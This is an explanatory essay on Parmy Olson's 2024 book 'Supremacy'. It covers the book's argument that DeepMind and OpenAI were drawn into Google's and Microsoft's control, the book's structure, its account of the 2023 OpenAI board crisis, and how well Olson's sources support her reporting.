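# Parmy Olson's "Supremacy": its argument, structure and sources

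## What is "Supremacy", and what does it argue?

*Supremacy: AI, ChatGPT and the Race That Will Change the World* is a 2024 non-fiction book by the technology journalist Parmy Olson. Its subjects are Demis Hassabis, who runs the AI laboratory DeepMind, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Both men set out to build a machine as intelligent as a human and to use it for the good of everyone. Olson argues that both tried to keep the largest technology companies from controlling that machine, but that Hassabis ended up serving Google and Altman ended up serving Microsoft.

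Olson is a Bloomberg Opinion columnist who previously reported for Forbes and The Wall Street Journal. Her earlier book, *We Are Anonymous* (2012, according to BookCurl), is about the hacker collective Anonymous. Olson writes in *Supremacy* that she sent her agent the idea for the book about a month after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and that she was still writing the last chapter in March 2024. St. Martin's Press published it in the United States on 10 September 2024, according to Kirkus Reviews, and Pan Macmillan published it in Britain two days later. It won the 2024 Financial Times and Schroders Business Book of the Year award, according to NetGalley.

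Hassabis grew up in north London, where he was a chess prodigy and then designed video games as a teenager. After his own games company failed, he took a doctorate in neuroscience, and in 2010 he founded DeepMind with Shane Legg, a researcher from New Zealand, and Mustafa Suleyman, who was more interested in politics and philosophy than in computing. Google later bought the company. Altman is about ten years younger and comes from St. Louis. He left Stanford University to start a company that did poorly, and made his name running Y Combinator, a programme that funds and coaches young technology firms. He co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit a few years after DeepMind began.

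### A goal that few researchers took seriously

Both men wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human ability across most mental tasks. Olson traces the term to Legg. Some years before DeepMind existed, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel asked several colleagues to help him title a book about machines with human abilities, and Legg suggested the phrase. Until then, people in the field had spoken of "powerful" or "real" AI. The word "general" was more precise because a person can do sums and also peel an orange or write a poem, whereas an engineer could at best build a machine that did one of those things well.

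In 2010 this was an eccentric thing to want. AI research had been through several rounds of excitement and disappointment, and after each one funding shrank and progress slowed for years. The successes of the 1990s and 2000s were narrow, such as programs that recognised faces or speech, and most scientists in the field had stopped believing that they would lead to anything broader. Talking about human-level machines invited ridicule, and Olson compares announcing such a project in those days to announcing a plan to have one's body frozen. Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman met to plan their company in an Italian chain restaurant near University College London because, Legg told Olson, they did not want to be overheard.

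AGI has since become a respectable aim, but nobody has settled what would count as reaching it. In Olson's account, this vagueness made the goal easy to sell. In 2023 Altman talked of AGI bringing in trillions of dollars, which OpenAI would somehow share among the world's people. At Davos the following January, he said it would change the world and jobs much less than people think. Olson observes that none of the politicians and executives in the audience seemed troubled by the difference. She also argues that an undefined goal makes it hard to say where the ethical limits lie, and easier for a company to pass off commercial motives as service to humanity. In *The Race for AI Supremacy*, an interview for Tech Policy Press, Hendrix (2024) asked her whether AGI would arrive in our lifetimes. She thought one could safely say yes, because the definition is so broad that people will apply the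 label to whatever exists by then.

### From public benefit to Big Tech

Olson argues that Hassabis and Altman started with sincere motives and ended up with a result neither had wanted. Hassabis hoped AGI would help cure diseases, explain where life came from and give some understanding of what reality is. One person who knew him told Olson that his main reason for building AGI was to look for God. Altman expected AGI to create so much wealth that everyone's standard of living would rise, and he told Olson that it might be the most remarkable tool human beings had ever made.

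At first, neither Altman nor Hassabis trusted a large technology company with artificial general intelligence (AGI), because such a company puts profit ahead of the public. So each looked for an unusual governance structure, the legal and board arrangements that decide who controls an organisation and in whose interest. Altman and his co-founders made OpenAI a nonprofit. Hassabis and his colleagues, already inside Google, spent years trying to break away and to put AGI under an ethics board. Olson told Hendrix that it had always intrigued her that the two men worried "not about killer robots, but about this corporate control of AI".

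That remark simplifies the book's account. In Olson's first chapter, Altman, then a student at Stanford, hears from the computer scientist Sebastian Thrun that an AI designed to survive and reproduce might wipe out life on Earth without any malice, much as people kill bacteria when they wash their hands. Altman concluded that somebody should build a safer AI before a dangerous one appeared, and Olson says this idea later drove him to found OpenAI. His distrust of corporations added to this older fear of the technology. The remark fits Hassabis better, since he gave little credit to fears that intelligent machines would destroy humanity.

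Hassabis and Altman then had to fund their work. Hassabis had already ruled out a university, where scientists spent at least half their time applying for grants and few had access to powerful enough computers. British investors offered DeepMind a few tens of thousands of pounds. Rich Silicon Valley backers, including Peter Thiel and Elon Musk, were more generous, but the work needed vast computing power, large amounts of data and researchers who could command enormous salaries. Only a handful of companies, which Olson and many others call Big Tech, had all of these. According to Publishers Weekly's review of *Supremacy* (2024), Hassabis sold DeepMind to Google to secure long-term funding. Altman moved OpenAI away from its nonprofit form so that it could take money from Microsoft.

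Olson turns in her last chapter to other people who tried to stay independent, to show that the problem went beyond Hassabis and Altman and their decisions. Suleyman left Google and started Inflection, a chatbot company with a legal duty to the public interest and more than a billion dollars in capital. Microsoft soon hired most of its team, including Suleyman. Sridhar Ramaswamy, once head of advertising at Google, founded Neeva, a search engine funded by subscriptions instead of tracking its users. Early in 2023 it had an AI tool for summarising search results, well before Google released its chatbot Bard, but Ramaswamy had to close the business within months. These cases are good evidence of how hard independence had become by 2023, but weaker evidence about the years when Hassabis and Altman made their choices, because AI models were far smaller then and ChatGPT had not yet set off the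 race.

Olson's last step is to argue that dependence changed the founders' aims. The partners that Hassabis and Altman needed "are optimizing for profit and growth", she told Hendrix, so the two men "had to let those humanitarian goals fade into the background". Her best example is Hassabis. The physics that first drew him to AI had become what he described as a hobby, studied at home late at night, while by day he managed more than five thousand AI researchers at Google, up from about four hundred. Andrew Hill of the Financial Times, quoted on Five Books' page *Books by Parmy Olson*, summarizes the thesis well when he says that the founders had the vision and the ability but "have been corralled by corporate interests".

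Both founders reject this part of the argument, and Olson prints their replies. Altman told her that his principles had not changed and that OpenAI learns to make useful tools by putting them into people's hands. Hassabis, asked whether AGI still needed the ethics board he once wanted, answered that DeepMind had matured and could now improve billions of lives, and that Google was a wonderful place. Suleyman questioned the premise, saying that a large company may deserve more trust than a small one because it has to answer in public to its shareholders and staff. Olson responds that shareholders want growth every quarter. That is a fair point against Suleyman, but it shows only that Google and Microsoft have a strong motive to put profit first, not how often that motive conflicts with curing diseases or spreading wealth.

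The title refers to this struggle over control. "If I could have named it Governance, I would've called it Governance," Olson told Hendrix, adding that nobody would buy a book with such a boring name. By "supremacy" she means having the final say over AI. Her thesis depends less on the rivalry between the two founders than on the failure of their arrangements for sharing that say with others. She compares the force that defeated those arrangements to a gravitational pull. The comparison suits her argument because gravity depends on mass, not intentions. Google and Microsoft were so big, and AGI was so expensive, that the companies did not have to plot against anybody's ideals.

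The prologue makes the same point with a historical example. Thomas Edison and George Westinghouse were both inventors before they were businessmen, and each wanted his own system to carry electricity to millions of customers. Westinghouse's was more efficient and became the standard. But Olson writes that the real winner of the "war of the currents" was a corporation, General Electric. The parallel is closer than she spells out, since General Electric was formed in a merger that absorbed Edison's own company, rather as Google absorbed DeepMind. Readers therefore learn within a few pages that neither Altman nor Hassabis wins.

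Olson objects to corporate control because of the harms she expects from it, and she puts those already under way first, though many people who fear AI would rank them differently. In the prologue she describes utopia and the end of civilisation as science-fiction scenarios that distract people from subtler damage. Concentrated power heads her list, and in her own summary, *AI's Journey from Good Intentions to Supremacy and Exploitation*, she puts the combined market value of the six biggest technology companies at nearly $16 trillion. She also points to bias in image generators, which produced white men when asked for a chief executive and black men when asked for a criminal. She warns that whole creative trades may collapse, and says young illustrators already wonder whether art school is worth the trouble. Hardly anyone oversees any of this, she adds, and the European Union's AI Act was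 the one law she could point to in 2024. She even reads the best-known story of AI catastrophe, in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a superintelligence that turns all the world's resources into paperclips, as an allegory of technology companies that pursue growth without regard to anything else. The publisher's description, reproduced in the College of Europe's catalogue entry for *Supremacy*, likewise calls the spread of flawed and biased technology for profit "the real threat".

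### Who is to blame

Olson criticizes the companies more harshly than their two founders. She noted that the press had begun to portray Altman as a villain, but told Hendrix, "I don't see any real Machiavellian intent for either of these figures." In her prologue, she writes of idealism mixed with naivety and ego. In a line that Kirkus Reviews quotes, she writes that the companies have "cut corners and misled the public about their products".

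The fault Olson returns to most often in both men is the wish to be first. Altman liked to quote a short story in which the people who survive a dangerous technology are those who show caution without fear, and he saw himself in that description. Olson finds it ironic that he then hurried to get AI systems to market before everyone else, including Google. Hassabis, who had been winning games since he was four, also wanted to be first. Near the end of the book, she writes that neither man knew how AGI was supposed to produce discoveries or wealth, or whether it might be destructive. They knew only that they had to keep moving and get there before anyone else. She then says outright that they gave up utopia and scientific discovery for prestige and money. This harsher judgment is hard to reconcile with her statement to Hendrix that the goals had to fade.

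Olson wavers on whether the two companies had to abandon their original ethical vision. When Hendrix asked whether they could ever have kept to it, she replied that "maybe that would've always been the inevitable outcome" in the world as it is, and that they might have managed it in some parallel universe. Elsewhere she describes a choice. In her summary, Altman makes a U-turn on his founding principles, and the book's closing lines, which Kirkus Reviews reprints, place him and Demis Hassabis among innovators who "tweaked their ideals to stay in a race and build power". If the outcome was inevitable, there is not much to reproach the two men for, since a compromise implies that they could have done something else.

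Olson's last chapter contains part of an answer, although she does not develop it. She suggests that building AI for narrow tasks might have been safer. Such AI was possible to build, though it would not have attracted the near-religious devotion or the investment that AGI did. On this reading, the pull of Big Tech was almost irresistible for anyone determined to reach AGI first, but that determination was the founders' own. Olson's two descriptions can then both be true, since one is about what competing to build AGI required and the other is about the decision to compete.

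## How does the book tell the story, from two childhoods to the OpenAI crisis?

*Supremacy*, which also exists in a Lithuanian edition, Olson's *Dominavimas* (2025), has a prologue and sixteen chapters in four named parts.

| Part | Chapters |
|---|---|
| 1. The Dream | High School Hero; Winning, Winning, Winning; Save the Humans; A Better Brain; For Utopia, for Money; The Mission |
| 2. The Leviathans | Playing Games; Everything Is Awesome; The Goliath Paradox |
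| 3. The Bills | Size Matters; Bound to Big Tech; Myth Busters |
| 4. The Race | Hello, ChatGPT; A Vague Sense of Doom; Checkmate; In the Shadow of Monopolies |

Olson described the book's structure a little differently on the podcast Keen On America. She said the first half is about the two men's lives, a section in the middle deals with the ethics of AI and of AI research, and the last quarter is "almost like a polemic".

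The chapters fit that description only roughly. The first seven stay close to the two founders, beginning with Altman and moving between America and Britain every chapter or two. But the discussion of ethics is more scattered than she suggests. Olson attacks corporate funding of academic research in chapter 6, during the account of OpenAI's founding, citing a 2022 study that found the share of papers with ties to big technology companies had more than tripled in a decade, to 66%. Chapter 8 leaves both founders to tell the life story of Timnit Gebru, a researcher who studied racial bias in AI and later lost her job at Google. The polemic also starts early, as chapter 8 opens with several pages on the market value of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and its peers, and on Facebook's part in the violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar. And the final quarter has a good deal of plot, including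 ChatGPT and its aftermath.

### Two childhoods and two companies

Altman's story starts in St. Louis, at a private school called John Burroughs. He was openly gay in a conservative city, captained the water polo team and had no fear of adults. When the head of physical education objected to the team stripping down to their swimming trunks on stage, Altman went straight to the principal, Andy Abbott, whose office he often visited with an idea or a complaint. With Abbott's approval, he set up the school's first support group for gay students, which about a dozen joined within a year, and he pressed teachers to put stickers on their doors marking their classrooms as safe.

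Altman then took the cause to a morning assembly. His group had put a numbered slip on every chair, and he asked everyone with a certain number to stand. About sixty did, and he told the hall that this was how many of them were gay, one in ten. Members of the Christian club had stayed away in protest, so he went back to Abbott and demanded that the school count them as absent from class. Abbott resisted for a while but now thinks Altman was probably right. Olson draws the lesson about power that ambitious ideas make enemies, and that a young man who has them needs important people on his side.

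Olson finds the same talent in everything Altman did next. At Stanford, he covered most of his living costs by playing poker at a casino in San Jose, where he learned to bluff and to read other players. When Paul Graham, who founded Y Combinator, suggested that the nineteen-year-old wait a year before joining, Altman replied that he was coming anyway. Graham liked that response, and years later he chose Altman to run the programme without drawing up a list of other candidates. Altman also persuaded several American mobile operators to install Loopt, his app for finding friends on a map, though hardly anybody wanted it.

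In the most important episode from the Loopt years, some men were forcing their wives to install the app so that they could track them. When Jessica Lessin of The Wall Street Journal called about it, Altman willingly discussed the problem and emailed her a long document listing the app's dangers. Olson reads this as a clever public relations tactic that he would use again, because critics have little left to say once he has admitted the dangers himself. She adds that shutting the app down would have been the most honest course. Altman instead let users fake their location.

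Hassabis, by contrast, learns from losing. His mother was a devout Baptist from Singapore and his father a Greek Cypriot who went from job to job, and the family had moved ten times by the time he was twelve. At eleven he played a Danish champion for ten hours at a chess tournament in Liechtenstein, then resigned because he believed he was beaten. His opponent showed him how he could have forced a draw. Hassabis looked round the hall and decided that all these brilliant people were wasting their minds on a game. He gave up tournaments, although he ranked second in the world for his age group. At sixteen he read the physicist Steven Weinberg's book about the search for a final theory of the universe. He was shocked at how little progress physicists had made and thought they might need help from a very clever computer.

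His second defeat was in business. He had already designed *Theme Park*, which Olson says sold fifteen million copies, when he founded Elixir Studios to make a game about overthrowing a dictatorship. He wanted a million simulated citizens, and enough detail for a player to zoom in from a satellite view to a petal on a balcony. The team spent four of the five years on the technology, and the game was dull. Elixir closed in 2005. Joe McDonagh, its chief designer, remembers an industry veteran laughing at the mention of the company. In Olson's account, Hassabis should have been using games to improve AI rather than using AI to improve games.

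Hassabis then did a doctorate in neuroscience at University College London. He wanted to learn how the brain worked because it was the only proof that general intelligence was possible. Scientists had thought of the hippocampus mainly as a region for memory. His brain scans showed that it is also active when people imagine things, which suggests that remembering is partly reconstruction. A leading journal counted the work among the year's most important breakthroughs, and it earned him other scientists' respect after his humiliation in the games industry.

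Olson shows how each man's character shaped his company. She told Keen On America that Altman wanted power and influence, while Hassabis was "a little bit more driven by prestige" and used to tell his engineers that they would measure success by winning two or three Nobel Prizes within ten years. Hassabis shared the chemistry prize in October 2024, a month after the book came out. DeepMind was hierarchical, and researchers with doctorates got time with Hassabis while others mostly did not. One employee told the personnel department that it would save time if the canteen served strawberries without their green tops, and two days later it did. OpenAI had more engineers, hackers and former start-up founders. Anyone there could talk to Altman, who spent about a third of his time on recruitment and sometimes interviewed a candidate for hours.

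This contrast explains some things. A laboratory that rewards papers in *Nature* will tend to hold a system back until it is impressive, while one full of people from start-ups will want to see what the public does with it. But OpenAI did not fit this pattern in its early years. By Olson's own account, it worked on video games and robotics, much as DeepMind did, because it was afraid of losing Elon Musk's money, so its funding explains those years better than the founders' childhoods do.

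Hassabis and Altman were also more alike than the book's pairing of them suggests. Hassabis was a good salesman too. He boasted to the magazine *Edge* that readers of *The Economist* would want to play his games, and he won Peter Thiel's attention at a party with a remark about the balance between the knight and the bishop in chess. People at DeepMind also differed in their approach. Suleyman, like Altman, wanted to release AI early and improve it with feedback from the real world. Once, while Hassabis was out of the office, Suleyman had an employee change the company's slogan so that it promised to make the world better, but Hassabis had it changed back.

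Telling the story through two rivals also leaves little room for anybody else. Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor, sent Google's co-founder Larry Page a four-page proposal for brain-like AI in 2011, and it became Google Brain, the company's AI laboratory. Ng had already noticed that neural networks, software that learns patterns from large amounts of data, got better as they got bigger. OpenAI later built its success on that observation. Dario Amodei appears in chapter 6 as a visitor who asks what OpenAI is for, and Greg Brockman, one of its founders, admits that the goal is a little vague. Amodei joined soon afterwards, then left with several colleagues and started Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic and Meta, whose AI laboratory dates from 2013, are hard to fit into a contest between Altman and Hassabis. Focusing on the two men's childhoods is also in some tension with the book's thesis. If the pull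 of Big Tech was as strong as Olson says, two other founders with quite different childhoods should have ended up in much the same place.

### OpenAI finds a method and a patron

OpenAI began with an email Altman sent to Musk on 25 May 2015, saying that somebody ought to build AGI before Google did. A month later he proposed a laboratory that would put safety first, with a nonprofit in control of the technology, and Musk agreed to everything. Musk had invested in DeepMind, by then part of Google, and had come to distrust both Hassabis and Page. At a conference in Puerto Rico, he and Page had argued in front of other guests over whether a superintelligence might destroy humanity, and Page had accused him of discriminating against other species, meaning future digital beings.

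That summer, about a dozen researchers came to a dinner Altman arranged at the Rosewood, a hotel near Silicon Valley's big investment firms. They worried that they were too late, because Google and Facebook already had the best people. Brockman, a former chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, signed up on the drive home and took charge of organising the new laboratory. His most important recruit was Ilya Sutskever, a specialist in deep learning, the branch of AI that uses neural networks with many layers. Sutskever left Google Brain even though it had offered him about three times as much as OpenAI's $2 million a year.

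OpenAI announced its launch in December 2015, at a conference in Montreal, with pledges of $1 billion. Olson cites tax filings showing that it collected only a little over $130 million from donors over several years. She puts Musk's share at between $50 million and $100 million, though OpenAI later gave a figure under $45 million. About thirty researchers worked in Brockman's apartment, at the kitchen table or on the sofa. They built a system to play the video game *Dota* and a robotic hand to solve a Rubik's cube. When staff asked what this had to do with helping humanity, Brockman told them that without such projects OpenAI might not exist in a few years.

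It was not enough for Musk, who thought OpenAI was falling hopelessly behind. He proposed to take control and merge it with Tesla, but Altman and the others refused. Musk left the board in February 2018. OpenAI gave a possible conflict of interest with Tesla as the reason, which most of the staff took for a cover story. Olson's chronology slips when she illustrates the takeover bid with an email she dates to December 2018, ten months after Musk had gone. The email, in which he laments that humanity's future now depends on Hassabis, shows what he thought of OpenAI's chances, but it cannot have been part of the bid.

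By then OpenAI had the beginnings of a better idea, which came from Google. In 2017, eight researchers there published the transformer, a design for neural networks. Earlier language systems mostly processed sentences one word at a time. A transformer takes in a whole passage at once and calculates how much each word matters to the meaning of every other word. This lets it connect "it" with the trophy in "the trophy didn't fit in the case because it was too big". Because the calculations run in parallel, engineers can spread them over thousands of chips and train far larger models on far more text.

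Alec Radford, a young researcher at OpenAI, had been trying to get neural networks to write. In 2017 he trained one to predict the next character in millions of Amazon reviews, and found that it had also learned to tell praise from complaint without being taught to. Sutskever saw that the transformer would let them do this on a much larger scale. In 2018 Radford, Sutskever and two colleagues built the first GPT, a transformer that learned to predict the next word in thousands of unpublished books and then needed only a little extra training for tasks such as answering questions. Generating text mattered because a model has to pick up grammar, facts and some of the patterns of reasoning to predict the next word well, and the training material needs no human labels. One model could therefore do many jobs. GPT-2 followed in 2019 with about 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside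 a network, and GPT-3 in 2020 with 175 billion.

Olson argues that Google did not do this first because of its size. She says her long account of Alphabet's wealth explains why Google struggled to make ethical AI and to turn new ideas into products. This is plausible. Google earned most of its money from advertising beside search results, and a machine that answered questions directly, sometimes wrongly, put both that income and Google's reputation at risk, while OpenAI had neither to lose.

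With Musk gone, Altman needed at least tens of millions of dollars to pay OpenAI's bills, and rich people were reluctant to give away that much with no hope of a return. In March 2019 OpenAI set up a company with "capped" profits underneath the nonprofit. The first investors could make up to a hundred times their money, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit, whose board kept control. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July, partly as computing on its own cloud service, and became the main seller of OpenAI's technology. It put in about $2 billion more over the next few years. In January 2023 it announced a further investment that press reports put at $10 billion.

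In chapter 6 Olson likens the new structure to a start-up changing its business plan. The comparison is a little unfair, because Microsoft got no seat on the board and the directors had no duty to make money for investors. On paper, the directors could still dismiss Altman whenever they thought the mission required it.

### ChatGPT and the end of DeepMind's shelter

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview. The underlying model was only a small advance on those OpenAI already sold to programmers, but now anybody could talk to it, and a million people signed up within five days. Google's managers declared a "code red", and in February 2023 they announced a rival, Bard. Bard made a mistake about the James Webb Space Telescope in a promotional clip, and Alphabet's market value fell by about $100 billion in a day.

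In April, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain and put Hassabis in charge of the combined laboratory, Google DeepMind. In Olson's story, this is the counterpart to Altman's deal with Microsoft, and an earlier chapter prepares for it well. There she observes that Ng had unwittingly done Hassabis a great favour, because Google Brain improved the targeting of advertisements and so left DeepMind mostly free to pursue its science. Hassabis had also been protected by Page, who shared his belief in AGI, but Page stopped running Google in 2015 and Alphabet in 2019. The merger ended what remained of that protection. Hassabis had more researchers and computing power than ever, but he now had to catch up with a chatbot.

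The prologue gives a generous account of the same events, in which Altman deserves credit for ChatGPT and Hassabis for its early arrival. Hassabis's effect on the timing is hard to prove, but Altman and Musk did found OpenAI largely because DeepMind existed.

### The five days in November

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The four directors who made the decision were Sutskever, the technology executive Adam D'Angelo, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and the AI policy researcher Helen Toner. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned within hours. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Microsoft, which had by then committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, heard the news shortly before the public did.

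On Sunday Altman returned to OpenAI's office to negotiate. The talks failed, and the board hired Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, as the second interim chief in three days. Late that night Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI laboratory at Microsoft and that their colleagues could join them. On Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever also signed it and said he regretted what he had done. By Tuesday night Altman had his job back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Microsoft soon received a non-voting observer seat.

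As early as chapter 5, Olson tells the reader that an ideological clash between people who want to build AGI as fast as possible and people who fear it will end the world would one day put Altman's job in jeopardy. She also told Keen On America that both founders' efforts at governance "just really fell apart" under the pull of the big technology companies. The crisis is her best example of this, because the directors used the one real power the nonprofit had kept and lost within five days.

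Later evidence has weakened the first of these explanations. In October 2025 Sutskever testified under oath in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had sent the three outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a persistent pattern of lying and of setting his executives against one another. Much of the material was screenshots from Murati, and Sutskever had been thinking about Altman's removal for at least a year. Two 2025 books, Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* and Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, describe the same complaints. In Hagey's account, Altman told colleagues that OpenAI's lawyers had excused a new model from a safety review, when they had not. Safety was therefore a factor, but the directors' main grievance was that they could not rely on what Altman told them. A law firm's review had already found in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concerns about the safety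 of OpenAI's products.

In this light, some of Olson's early material holds up better than her own explanation. Altman, then a poker player with an app to promote, disarmed a reporter by volunteering the app's faults, which resembles the board's later accusation that he managed what it knew. Olson gathered such stories but declined to see anything Machiavellian in him.

Olson's point about control holds up, with two qualifications. First, Microsoft's offer gave the staff somewhere to go, but they had their own reasons to want Altman back, including a planned sale of their shares to other investors that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Second, the directors contributed to their own defeat. They never explained their reasons convincingly to the staff, and Sutskever testified that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. A better-prepared board might still have lost with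 that much money at stake, but the events of November 2023 don't show whether it would have.

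## How does Olson know what happened inside DeepMind and OpenAI?

To describe what happened inside DeepMind and OpenAI, Olson used her own earlier reporting, interviews with named and unnamed people, and a great deal of published work. DeepMind was hard to report on. In its first years under Google, its website was an almost blank page with a round logo, and staff left out the office address when they wrote to job candidates. Someone met each candidate at King's Cross station in London and walked them to the office.

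### Who talked to her

In a note at the end of the book, Olson explains that when a person "says" or "recalls" something in the present tense, she heard it in her own interview. The note names Hassabis and Altman among the people she interviewed. By that rule, she also interviewed Shane Legg, Andrew Ng, Altman's old principal Andy Abbott, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who invested early in DeepMind. They are most useful on what they saw themselves. Legg, for instance, told her that famous people rang DeepMind's researchers unexpectedly and offered to triple their pay. He was at DeepMind at the time, but his story also makes the sale to Google look unavoidable.

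Many others appear only as former employees or people familiar with a matter, because they feared the consequences of speaking. Olson writes in her acknowledgements that these sources include senior executives, and that some described a deep unease about Big Tech's control of AI, which is also the book's central concern. People who worry about Google's power have more reason to spend hours talking to a journalist who shares that worry than people who are content at Google, so her unnamed sources probably tend to agree with her.

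Olson's labels for her unnamed sources are also vague. A "person familiar with a contract" may be a founder, a lawyer or a banker, and two such descriptions may refer to the same person. This matters more for striking claims than for dull ones. For example, Olson reports that Musk called Hassabis the Hitler of AI, and her only source is one former OpenAI employee.

Olson lists her published sources chapter by chapter. They range from Tad Friend's profile of Altman in The New Yorker to court filings, technical papers and a church newsletter in which Hassabis's mother answers questions. While running, Olson also listened to many hours of podcasts with the founders, and kept stopping to type notes into her phone. But the book has no numbered notes, so a reader who wants to trace a sentence has to guess which listed source it came from.

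Olson had already reported on DeepMind for The Wall Street Journal. She told Keen On America that she thought she had broken the story of the bullying complaints against Suleyman, after which DeepMind brought in an outside lawyer and took away his management duties. Suleyman has since said he drove people too hard. Olson also covered DeepMind's attempt to leave Google, and she told Hendrix that this was one of her reasons for writing the book.

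### A sample from 2017

An extract about 2017, printed in the Indian magazine Outlook Business, is a good example of Olson's method. It begins with Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and an early donor to OpenAI, who wanted Altman and Hassabis to "smoke the peace pipe". Olson got the phrase from an unnamed person who heard him use it. The occasion was a conference on AI safety in California that January, which is easy to check because the host, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks called the Future of Life Institute, published the names of those who came. Olson is less careful about Hoffman's position, calling him an OpenAI board member although he was not among the directors OpenAI named in February 2018.

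After the conference, Hoffman tried to arrange a dinner. Altman disliked the idea, arguing that Hassabis was uncooperative and seemed unconcerned about AI's existential risks. Hoffman brought Suleyman instead, and the evening went well. Olson gives no source for any of this. Only a few people could have known Altman's reasons, and she interviewed Altman but does not attribute them to him.

Olson has better evidence for the recruiting emails. She writes that Hassabis used to email OpenAI's leaders to remind them that he could outbid them for talent, and that OpenAI's managers showed these messages to engineers they hoped to hire. A former employee remembers the argument: "If we're not going to be successful, why would he send these emails?" This is good evidence of how OpenAI recruited but weaker evidence of what Hassabis wrote, since Olson doesn't quote any of the emails. Court papers made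 public after her book came out support her general account. They show that in December 2015, just before OpenAI's launch, Altman warned Musk that DeepMind was about to make massive counteroffers to everyone OpenAI had hired.

Altman was also poaching. Olson's source for his approaches to DeepMind's engineers is "someone close to OpenAI", who could be an employee, an investor or a friend. She suggests that these approaches provoked Hassabis's emails, but she says "maybe", so this is a guess. The firmest testimony in the extract is a former employee's account of a minor event, an interview with Altman during an hour's walk around San Francisco.

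Every unnamed source in these pages worked at OpenAI or was close to it, except whoever overheard Hoffman. Nobody from DeepMind gives the company's side of the quarrel, which may be why Hassabis comes across as the more aggressive of the two men.

The extract also shows how much Olson relies on other journalists. She cites nobody when she describes Alec Radford's unsuccessful attempt to train a language model on two billion Reddit comments. Steven Levy had told that story in Wired a year earlier, and her source list for the chapter includes his article.

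### The sale and the ethics board

Olson's most distinctive reporting is about DeepMind's relations with Google. Readers can also now check this part of her reporting best, because another author has since spent far more time with Hassabis than she did.

Facebook made the first offer for DeepMind. Olson told Keen On America that it was worth $800 million, and in the book she attributes the figure to a person familiar with the offer. It excludes the bonuses that founders usually get for staying on. Suleyman proposed that DeepMind should sell only if a separate board had legal control over any superintelligence it built. Hassabis and Legg opposed this at first, but he persuaded them. Mark Zuckerberg refused the condition. Musk then offered to buy DeepMind with Tesla shares, and the founders turned him down too, partly because they did not trust him with AGI.

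Google offered less money and accepted the terms. It promised that nobody would use DeepMind's technology for military purposes, and its executives signed an ethics and safety agreement, drafted by London lawyers, that put any future AGI under an ethics board. Hassabis explained to Olson that a technology that powerful needed responsible people in charge of it. Hal Hodson had already described the agreement in The Economist's magazine *1843* in March 2019, and Olson lists his article among her sources.

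Olson told Keen On America that the sale took place in 2015, but Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. The price is harder to confirm because Google never announced it. Olson says $650 million, while IMD's *Inside the rebel mind of Google's AI pioneer* (2021) gives a reported $600 million. British newspapers put it at £400 million, then worth about $650 million, so her figure may be theirs converted to dollars. Facebook's offer was higher than any of these estimates.

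The ethics board met about a year after the sale, at the headquarters of Musk's rocket company SpaceX. Olson lists Musk, Hoffman, Larry Page, Sundar Pichai, Google's chief lawyer Kent Walker, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord and the three founders among those present. Soon afterwards, Google told the founders that it no longer wanted the board. It said that the arrangement was legally impossible and that some members had conflicts of interest, as Musk planned to support other AI projects. Some members thought these reasons were absurd and suspected that Google did not want to give up a profitable technology.

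The first reason looks stronger in hindsight, because before the end of 2015 Musk had co-founded OpenAI and Hoffman had pledged money to it. Two members of the board that was to control DeepMind's AGI were therefore backing DeepMind's main rival. Olson does not weigh this against the other members' suspicions, and no Google executive responds to those suspicions on the record. She also told Keen On America that the ethics board "never actually happened", which is fair as a comment on its power, but by her own account the board did meet.

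### The plan to leave Google

Google offered the founders one substitute after another. It first offered autonomy within Alphabet, which it was about to create. They discussed this for eighteen months, but when Google announced Alphabet, the new structure made no provision for DeepMind. Google then proposed making DeepMind an "Alphabet company" with its own accounts, but withdrew the proposal because AI had become too important to its business. Its third proposal was a partial separation, in which Alphabet would keep a stake.

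A person familiar with the document told Olson that this time Google's leaders signed a term sheet, a usually non-binding outline of a deal, promising at least $10 billion over ten years for an independent DeepMind. Hassabis told colleagues more than once how pleased he was that Pichai had signed it himself. The founders hired investment bankers and two London law firms to work out the details.

They called the new organisation a global interest company, and it was to resemble a United Nations agency more than a business. An operating board of the three founders, three people from Google (Page, Sergey Brin and Pichai) and three independent directors would run it by majority vote, so neither the founders nor Google could outvote the other without help from the independents. Six separate trustees, whose names and decisions would be public, would hold DeepMind to its social and ethical mission.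 Alphabet would get an exclusive licence to whatever improved Google's search engine, while most of DeepMind's money and staff would go into work on drugs, health care and climate change.

The founders asked Barack Obama, a former vice president and a former CIA director to be trustees. Olson told Hendrix that the former vice president was Al Gore. A well-informed source told her that several of the people they asked had agreed. She does not say which ones, so readers can't ask them to confirm it.

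Her account of the plan also draws on named sources. Legg told her on the record that the founders wanted enough independence to act if a very powerful AGI seemed near. Suleyman had already described the global interest company and its trustees in his own book, *The Coming Wave* (2023), which she lists as a source. But the strongest evidence that Google ever meant to let DeepMind leave is the price and signatures on the term sheet, which nobody outside the negotiations has published.

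While DeepMind's founders negotiated their exit from Google, the company was becoming harder to separate because its work was showing Google what it would lose. About twenty of its researchers were improving products such as YouTube's recommendations and Google's advertising. A person who knew the contracts told Olson that Google had agreed to give DeepMind half of the money these improvements brought in.

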